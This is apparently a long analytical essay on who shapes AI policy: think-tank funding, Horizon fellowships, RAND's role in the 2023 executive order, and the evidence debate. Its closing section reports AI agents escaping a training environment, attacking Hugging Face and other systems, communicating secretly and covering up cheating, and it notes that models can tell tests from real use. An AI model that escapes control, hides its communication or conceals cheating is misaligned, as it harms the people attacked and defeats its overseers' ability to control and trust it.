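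The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records to describe a secondment under the same law. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly.

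Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work, even though nearly all of CSET's own money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. He said he followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

The practice extends beyond people who worry about extinction. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed a report that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid a science official while he worked at the White House. Schmidt Futures is the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had invested heavily in AI companies.

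Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce recruited its own experts. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a hostile account of their backgrounds, lists Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and David Krueger among them. Krueger had studied under Bengio and was one of two people with the title of expert researcher. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, was on leave from Entrepreneur First, a company in which two of DeepMind's founders had invested.

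As chair, Ian Hogarth had to identify and deal with any private interests that conflicted, or might seem to conflict, with his public duties. The taskforce promised to apply its department's normal policy on conflicts of interest to the others, along with the usual rules on jobs taken after leaving. Reporters asked the department what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not reply.

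The silence doesn't mean that Christiano had such an interest, but it shows a limit of direct hiring. Outsiders can see who employs an expert, but they have to trust that somebody has checked the expert's earlier ties. A government that wanted advisers without such ties would also have had few people to choose from, because so many of the people who understood the newest models had worked for the companies building them.

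People also move out of government. According to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team*, most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks after he left office, and some joined AI companies. Their knowledge of how government makes decisions is useful to any organisation that wants to influence future decisions.

### The Horizon fellowships

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, got the idea for the Horizon Institute for Public Service while recruiting staff at CSET. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was safer to hire policy people and teach them some AI than to hire engineers who knew nothing about policy. He wanted to make it easier for engineers to move into policy.

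Horizon fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then talk to possible hosts, and if both sides agree, Horizon funds a placement of one or two years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay modest because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary. A Rutgers notice gives a pay range of $78,000 to more than $190,000 for 2027. The programme has added a senior level, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

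Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Politico wrote that the foundation "effectively created" Horizon. Zwetsloot says that the foundation housed the programme until he could set up a separate non-profit, and that he ran it independently throughout.

Horizon has since found other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money. Its largest reported gift was $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures belongs to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. The gift was more than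 four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer. Photographs show at least two fellows at the September forum. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

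Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their funders have something to gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, was more worried that routing the money through Horizon made it harder to see that it came from Open Philanthropy.

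Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said that his fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology and did little on AI. Blumenthal's said that the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Supervision by senior aides protects against a fellow acting alone, but it works less well when the fellow knows far more about AI than anyone else in the office, because the supervisor may not notice what the fellow has left out.

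Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not choose which office a fellow joins, and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document does not directly contradict Zwetsloot, because someone can be interested in a risk and still think it is small, but it suggests that the foundation at first hoped to attract applicants with that interest.

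Not all the fellows have worked on the foundation's priorities. One helped run the health department's programme for free COVID-19 tests and masks, and others studied how to audit AI tools for fairness. Some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. But the Washington Examiner found two fellows who had worked on export controls restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Both received offers to stay in government.

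The same newspaper noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority for top chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Many Republican senators want to restrict China's access to chips without a fellow's prompting, so the placement alone is weak evidence that the fellow influenced the bill.

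The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown under President Trump. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job advertisement from early 2026, gives a total of more than 80 fellows since 2022, with 35 more to follow that year.

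Horizon has also added a "Career Accelerator", which offers up to $100,000 to people moving into AI policy, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). Another new fellowship places experienced specialists in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Horizon also runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, which has its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). This partnership suggests that Horizon does not exist only to promote one party's rules for AI.

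Fellows' influence can outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, says that everyone who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That includes jobs at think tanks, so they did not necessarily all stay in government. But a fellow who becomes a permanent committee aide may still be writing bills after the funder has moved on.

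### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

RAND is a large American think tank that does much of its research for the US government. Matheny, who had hired Buchanan at the White House, became its president and chief executive. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and reporters soon asked how much of it RAND had written.

The argument concerns section 4 of Biden's executive order on AI. In it, Biden told NIST, the standards agency, to develop safety standards for AI. He also required companies to tell the government when they were developing a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general model that could also be used to cause serious harm. They had to report how they trained the model and the results of their safety tests.

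Shortly before the order came out, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. He said he expected the White House to announce the action the following week.

Politico reported a larger role that December. Senator Ted Cruz repeated its findings in a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where Cruz was the senior Republican. RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues had reportedly given the White House "substantial" written drafts and been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

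These accounts differ less than they seem to, since a think tank could send officials several pages of suggested clauses and honestly call them recommendations. The important question is how much of RAND's wording officials kept, and nobody can judge that without comparing RAND's text with the White House's drafts.

Cruz also said that the order contained all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The timing fits Cruz's argument, but six weeks is a short time to change a long presidential order. If RAND was already helping with the draft, Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew were coming. Other people had also proposed some of the same measures. The July 2023 paper on frontier regulation, for example, had proposed a duty to report on the development of powerful models.

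In April 2023, Alstott circulated a plan for Congress to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND later said, it was unfinished. Matheny also recommended licensing to a House committee. The order required reports from companies but no licences, so if RAND wrote much of section 4, the result was milder than its leaders would have liked.

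Cruz thought the order was part of a plan to censor speech. In his letter, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. But he asked good questions. He wanted RAND to explain its part in drafting the order and to name everyone there who had advised the government on it. A full public answer would be useful even to people who don't share his suspicions.

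In April 2024, a RAND paper warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and on 23 January he told officials to review everything the government had done under it (order reprinted by CustomsMobile). The reporting duties had lasted less than 15 months. Researchers can get results faster through the White House than through Congress, but the next president can undo those results just as quickly.

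In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. In August, Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. It named only companies as participants in a meeting that day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. If outside researchers influenced this framework, the public will find their influence even harder to trace than in 2023, when the final text was available.

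### Who has paid for the research

Open Philanthropy's support for RAND and CSET is the best documented. The table lists the main gifts to both and the first gift to Horizon.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million | Starting the centre |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon | Nearly $3 million | The first fellows |
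| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, China studies and a research fund |
| 2024 | RAND | $7.5 million in two gifts | Emerging technology, including training and research |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
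| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

The gifts to RAND in the table total $42 million and left Matheny with a lot of freedom. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he could spend the $10.5 million at his discretion. Open Philanthropy said it made the first gift partly out of confidence in Matheny, whose work at CSET and the White House had impressed it. It repeated this reason in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*. The later gifts followed the same pattern, including the $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center and the money recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

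Open Philanthropy took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025.

Companies also pay for university research. Google gave Bengio's institute, Mila, $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020, and $1.5 million in 2022, according to Byline Times. Mila also received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, with Krueger's help. Bengio has called for much stricter rules on companies like Google, so this money evidently did not stop him from criticising the industry, though such funding might discourage a younger researcher whose whole salary depended on it.

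Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, has supported the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank that advises governments on using technology, through his foundation. Oracle sells computing services to governments, so he has a commercial reason to want them to adopt AI. A foundation worried about catastrophe has reasons to want governments to slow down or add safeguards, so readers who check only one kind of funder will miss some of the interests trying to persuade ministers.

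Philanthropic and company money can also be hard to separate. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go to his philanthropic work, and in 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic did well. The same couple's philanthropy funds people who advise the government on regulating companies like Anthropic.

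### A study of the AI safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, is an ethnographic study of the people behind much of this work and of how their field produces and spreads its ideas. It covers four areas: web forums and career advice, attempts to forecast AI's progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" argues that several overlapping groups have become one epistemic community. Its members draw on effective altruism, research into existential risk, and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. The paper describes an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, starts following online forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and takes a job building language models. At each step, the student meets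 people who already share the same concerns. When some of these people later work in companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's ideas with them.

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's projects. The fund closed within a year, after his company collapsed. The community carried on, which suggests that it did not depend on any one donor, though it still had others.

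*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws on the study's findings about close-knit networks that rely heavily on reputation. People in such a network may trust a claim because they know and respect whoever made it. This saves time when the person is right, but if the person is wrong, everyone may repeat the mistake, and the field risks becoming a monoculture.

Navaie also checked ten papers about keeping AI systems aligned with human values, and none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and ten is too few for a good estimate, but the result is what one would expect in a field where people partly rely on reputation instead of checking claims.

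Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. They can therefore show that AI safety researchers share ideas and habits, but not that these researchers are more alike than their critics are. Academic specialists of all kinds read the same journals and hire one another's students, so anyone making the comparison would need to find out whether AI safety researchers punish or ignore dissent more than other specialists do.

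*Whose Safety?* (2026) measures how far apart the safety and ethics fields are, using 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. About 97% of the safety papers appeared in machine learning and language processing conferences and journals, and only 63 appeared in the three main ethics venues. Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: interpreting how models work internally, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training them to behave as intended.

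Hardly any of these papers dealt directly with the catastrophic risks that people in the field mention in public. Most of the field's peer-reviewed work is ordinary engineering research on existing models, which complicates the usual picture of a community obsessed with extinction. Some of its work on catastrophe appears on forums and in think tank reports, where fewer outsiders review it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

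### Do funders choose the questions?

Critics of these networks may argue that funders decide what researchers study, that funders change what researchers conclude, or that well-connected groups keep others out. Critics often make several of these accusations at once, but each needs different evidence and would call for a different remedy.

Funders influence which questions get studied, and they are fairly open about it. Open Philanthropy listed its gifts to RAND under "potential risks from advanced AI". In 2020 it also gave the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, a grant specifically for its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Foundations that care about malaria likewise pay for malaria research, and few people object.

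Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that people in Washington feel Congress will give AI only one burst of attention before moving on. If most of the available experts are then paid to think about future catastrophe, legislators may have nobody to consult who has studied present harms such as biased hiring software. Deborah Raji of Berkeley feared that this would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

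Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the organization also funded people who did not share its concern about catastrophe. CSET pointed out that some of its own researchers stressed present harms. RAND said that analysts could study both kinds of risk at the same time. That is generally true, but RAND could assign more people to one subject only because somebody had paid for them. Those who want more work on present harms would do better to find a funder for it than to persuade Open Philanthropy to fund less.

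### Do funders change the answers?

This accusation is more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker and consists mostly of personal and financial ties. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October 2023 gift to RAND, was on Anthropic's board at the time. In September 2023, Matheny had become a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy and was then directing its AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president.

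Anyone with this many connections to a company should disclose them, and a government might reasonably keep that person away from decisions about the company. Such connections show a possible motive, but showing that a funder changed an answer would take evidence such as a draft whose conclusion changed after the funder read it, or researchers who changed their minds after a grant. Nobody has published such evidence about RAND, CSET or Horizon.

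Licensing is the most useful test of whether RAND was trying to please AI companies. RAND's leaders supported licences, which critics argued would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", which makes it less likely that RAND was trying to please Anthropic. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for OpenAI, because Sam Altman did support licensing.

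The dates also give the critics little support. Alstott was already circulating his licensing plan in April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift of that year to RAND, so he had probably formed his views well before the money could have affected them. It seems more likely that the foundation looked for people who already agreed with it, a possibility the Washington Examiner also raises. In that case, donors can make a view more prominent without changing anyone's mind.

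RAND says its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its findings. It also reviewed Matheny's position at Anthropic and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules for the most powerful models would cost rich companies more than small ones. Horizon says it refuses money from donors who want particular policy results.

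Such rules deal with crude interference, where a donor asks for a different conclusion. They do less about researchers who avoid annoying a donor because they hope for another grant. This kind of caution would be especially hard to study at CSET, because Open Philanthropy funded it from the start, leaving no earlier period for comparison.

### Do the networks keep rivals out?

The same few people turn up in many of these organisations. Matheny founded CSET, hired Buchanan from it, went on to lead RAND and sat on Horizon's advisory board. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes both came from CSET, and Horizon has placed fellows at both CSET and RAND. Raji said that the people in this network were "so homogenous in their ideology" that they coordinated much better than their critics. Belfield, writing as an insider in 2020, had listed a similar unity among AI researchers' strengths.

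However, some of the critics had good access of their own, and being better organised is not the same as shutting others out. Venkatasubramanian had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. In September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a briefing for Congress on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. These groups had less money and could not offer free staff to dozens of offices.

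That offer is probably the network's greatest advantage. A legislator's office with no AI specialist will gladly take one at no cost, and whoever pays for the specialists has some influence over what kind of person applies. Horizon has no monopoly, since other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress. Showing that the network excludes rivals would require evidence that offices turned away equally qualified people with other concerns, or that Horizon rejected them.

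Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had so few people with technical knowledge. Zwetsloot said government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. He said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. In 2026, Horizon still gave a lack of AI and cybersecurity experts in government as the reason for its new executive branch fellowship, according to Opportunity Desk.

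Those offices would not have been neutral without the fellows, because staff with no training in AI would have depended more on whoever came to explain it, and AI companies can afford to send people every week. Governments could pay for independent expertise, as Britain has tried to do at AISI. An office that can't could at least publish who pays each fellow and which bills the fellow has worked on.

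## The dispute over what evidence should count

Even an office with its own AI specialist has to decide how much evidence to require before it acts. Some researchers want strong evidence before a government restricts AI. Others think waiting mainly helps the AI companies, which hold much of the relevant information and can withhold it. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and both sides saw this as support for their views.

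### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that are ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

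The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, by which time there was robust evidence about AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity. For possible dangers from future capabilities, Bengio's team had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Tests before release only partly fill the gap, because they don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. Models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release.

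Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a new kind of AI model. If it acts early and the risk proves small, the restrictions will have wasted £2 billion in delayed products and paperwork. If it waits and the risk proves large, the delay will have caused £38 billion more damage than acting early. In this example, the other two outcomes, in which the government guesses right, cost nothing extra.

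| Probability that the risk is large | Expected cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £1.96 billion | £0.76 billion |
| 5% | £1.90 billion | £1.90 billion |
| 10% | £1.80 billion | £3.80 billion |
| 20% | £1.60 billion | £7.60 billion |

The expected cost of acting early is £2 billion times the probability that the risk is small. The expected cost of waiting is £38 billion times the probability that it is large. The two are equal when the probability that the risk is large is 2 ÷ (2 + 38), or 5%. Above 5%, the government should act early, even if the risk is probably small.

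The answer depends heavily on the other guesses. If early rules would prevent only half of the £38 billion in damage, the choice flips at a probability of about 9.5%. If the rules are also clumsy and would waste £10 billion, it flips at about 34%. For a risk like loss of control, researchers disagree about the probability, the damage and how well any rule would work, so two people can accept the same arithmetic and still want opposite policies.

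### Using policy to produce evidence

In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a proposal in *Science* for how evidence and AI policy should relate to each other. The group included Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who had just led California's report on frontier AI, and also Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson. Bommasani explains their reasoning in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025).

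AI policy has no settled standard for what counts as credible evidence. Health officials usually look for randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept forecasts based partly on theory. If officials applied the health standard to AI, they could say almost nothing about dangers that have not happened yet, but if they accepted any plausible theory, they would have to consider far too many possible dangers.

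The group wants officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as web search. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed attempt to make a poison and explain what went wrong may add a lot of risk, even if its written instructions add little.

Bommasani's group did not want governments to sit and wait for studies of marginal risk. It recommended several ways to get more evidence:

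- **Testing before release.** Developers should work with outside testers and disclose the conditions, such as how much time and access the testers had and whether they could publish bad results.
- **Disclosure.** Major companies should tell the public, as well as governments, more about how they handle risks. An index of 14 companies in 2024 had found that most shared little about this.
- **Monitoring after release.** Governments should collect reports of harm, as the United States does for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
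- **Protection for outside researchers.** Someone who tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions, in order to test its safeguards, may break the company's terms of service and face a ban or legal action. The group wanted a legal shield for people who do this in good faith and report what they find responsibly.

The group also wanted governments to act now where they already have good evidence. For example, companies that sell biological materials could screen their customers more carefully, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. For less certain risks, the group suggested agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular findings. A ministry might decide to require tighter security for a model if independent tests show that the model doubles a novice's success at some laboratory task. People could agree on this plan even if they disagree about whether a model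 will ever do that.

Plans of this kind are useful because they move the argument to an earlier stage, when somebody has to choose the task and the threshold, but they don't settle it. The group also said little about what to do if the evidence stays inconclusive for years, possibly because 20 people with quite different views had to sign the same article.

### The case against waiting for proof

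Five months earlier, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had criticised a shorter text that 17 of the same 20 scholars published in 2024. In that text, the scholars wanted a high standard of evidence for any risk used to justify "highly committal policy". They set four milestones, including a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm. Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to know when they had been reached. Other researchers had arguably completed the taxonomy already.

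They mainly argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group, and check that the training worked, while subtler prejudices remain in how the model describes people.

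An unprecedented event has no past cases to study. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights had helped persuade engineers that it was safe. Casper and colleagues also worry about who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

These biases are real, but they don't necessarily all lead officials to underestimate danger. Company secrecy probably does, while philanthropic funding for research on catastrophe might lead them to overestimate it, since people paid to look for a danger will find more signs of it than people who don't look. The safest conclusion is that the amount of published evidence about a risk is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

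Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence on AI with the campaigns that delayed rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three statements, one each about tobacco, AI and climate change, and invite readers to match each to its subject, which is hard to do. But similar wording doesn't prove a similar danger, and tobacco companies were hiding evidence of harm. The comparison also uses only cases in which the risk turned out to be real. One could make an equally good list of feared disasters that never happened, for which asking for more evidence would now look wise.

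The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will help reduce the uncertainty.

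The invented example shows why this is attractive. At a probability of 5%, acting early and waiting both have an expected cost of £1.9 billion. Suppose a reporting rule costs £100 million and always lets the government learn the size of the risk in time to make the right choice. The expected cost then falls to £100 million. If the rule works only half the time, the expected cost is still only £1.05 billion.

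They list 15 goals for rules of this kind, such as requiring companies to register advanced models, assess their risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a model down. The table shows how many of the 15 goals they judged each jurisdiction to have met by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Adopted | Partly adopted | Proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
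| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Britain started the summit series, yet its one success in the table was AISI, which can study a model but could not require a company to hand over any of the documents on the list. Parts of the table are now out of date. For example, California has since required large developers to report serious incidents, though Congress has not done so nationally.

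Most of the 15 goals involve documents because companies can have a legal incentive not to create them. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the records in court. A company that never investigates a danger has no records to hand over. If the law requires every developer to keep such records and lets outsiders examine them, companies lose this reason to stay ignorant.

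Developers may complain about the burden. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That is a good answer for those three companies, but not for a university laboratory or a start-up that crosses the same threshold. Developers may also fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules later. The reply is that this would happen only if the information persuaded officials that stricter rules were needed, and that evidence should influence policy in this way.

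The second reply is less convincing for the goal that would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, because those comparisons would affect who wins lawsuits as well as supply information.

### How far apart the two groups are

The disagreement had narrowed by the time the *Science* article came out. In it, Bommasani and his co-authors cited Casper and colleagues and acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to block rules. They also disclosed their business interests. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 text did not list five authors' ties to companies, including Li's World Labs, that AI rules might affect. That criticism may have prompted the disclosure, though scientific journals commonly ask for one.

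The two groups still disagree about thresholds based on computing power or cost. Bommasani's group warned governments not to rely on these thresholds alone. Casper and colleagues agree that they are a poor measure of risk, but think they may be the only practical one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They argue that when a threshold is used for a process rule, a mistake just means that some company fills in forms unnecessarily.

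Neither group says how much evidence would justify a ban. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) would postpone that decision. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. This could mean hiring technical staff and collecting information now. The plan is sensible if danger develops gradually, but if it develops within a few months, even a government with excellent staff could act too late.

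### The academic advice that policymakers hear

Academics who give governments very different advice often work from the same studies. Casper and Bommasani, for example, both helped write the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The disagreement is more about what to do with uncertain evidence and which harms deserve a government's limited time.

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are the best-known academics who warn of catastrophe. They think that a loss of control over advanced AI could be permanent, so a government could not learn from the first disaster. On this view, developers of the most capable systems should have to show that those systems are safe, instead of the state having to prove them dangerous. The scientists asked for something close to this in Venice in 2024.

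For innovation policy, this implies slower development at the frontier and more public money for safety research. It need not hold back a hospital that wants software to read X-rays. If the scientists are wrong about the danger, the harm will be a delay in useful systems and perhaps less competition for a few companies that can afford the safety work.

A second group of academics starts from the harm AI does now and the power it gives its owners. Nelson is one of its most prominent members. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, takes a more combative position in *AI Safety* (2024). He asks readers to imagine an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her race or gender. The program has no bug and nobody has hacked it. Unless the system explains its decisions, she may never know she has grounds to complain.

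Deepak P. fears that governments and companies will call such a system safe because the harm is invisible. He wants transparency about the code, the training data, the goals the system pursues (such as profit), and the reasons for each decision. He noticed that the British policy paper introducing AISI warned of AI concentrating unaccountable power in a few hands, but he found hardly any practical proposals for preventing it.

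He also claims that talk of AI safety had already changed the EU's AI Act for the worse. His evidence is a difference in wording between the 2021 draft law and a European Parliament press release from December 2023. This evidence is weak because a press release is not a law, and the Act's preamble still gives discrimination as an example of a systemic risk. His point about the rejected applicant doesn't depend on this claim.

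The policies that follow from this view concern how people use AI more than how fast it improves. A government might require employers and banks to explain automated decisions, or refuse to buy systems whose makers won't open them to inspection. It might also pay for computing power that universities and small companies can use. Nelson has worked with the researchers who fear catastrophe, as a senior adviser to Bengio's report, so the two concerns are compatible, though they compete for attention, money and time in parliament.

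Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that drastic controls are needed. They argue that AI is a normal technology that will change society gradually, because businesses and public bodies are slow to reorganise their work around an invention. That would give people time to notice and fix problems. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they say that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful", since there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate.

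The evidence on gradual change is mixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, although demand for junior workers seemed to be falling in some occupations, such as writing. Reorganising a company around a chatbot takes much longer than the few minutes needed to start using one.

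On this view, governments should help people adopt AI, strengthen ordinary defences such as cybersecurity, and make rules as harms become clear. They should not restrict research because of a guess about the distant future. But a government can't avoid guessing. If it declines to act in the invented example, it is betting that the probability is below 5%, even if nobody states the number. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the same reasoning would justify almost any rule, as long as somebody could imagine a large enough disaster.

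Narayanan and Nelson both signed the *Science* article, so they would probably give a minister similar advice on disclosure or outside testing. The minister would hear real disagreement about licences, pauses and bans.

### How the break-ins of 2026 changed the argument

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped their training environment during an exercise and attacked Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that the attack went on for days, until Hugging Face raised the alarm. The agents had communicated secretly on message boards, violated their instructions and covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. By October, agents from four developers had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia,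 according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

Until then, a sceptic could say that the evidence for dangerously disobedient AI came mostly from theory and laboratories. That is no longer true of break-ins, though it is still true of permanent loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues had defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and said that current systems were not capable of it. An attack that lasted several days does not contradict them, but it suggests that agents were better at some of the relevant skills than many officials would have guessed.

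The warnings became much more alarming in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said that in his personal view the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate such a probability.

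Coxon's main concern was automated AI research. He thought the danger could grow sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems might be able to design more powerful successors, which would then do the same. This matters for the evidence dilemma because it would leave less time between the first clear warning and the worst consequences. In their February edition, Bengio and colleagues had treated such a dramatic acceleration as one plausible path to 2030, along with a slowdown and steady progress.

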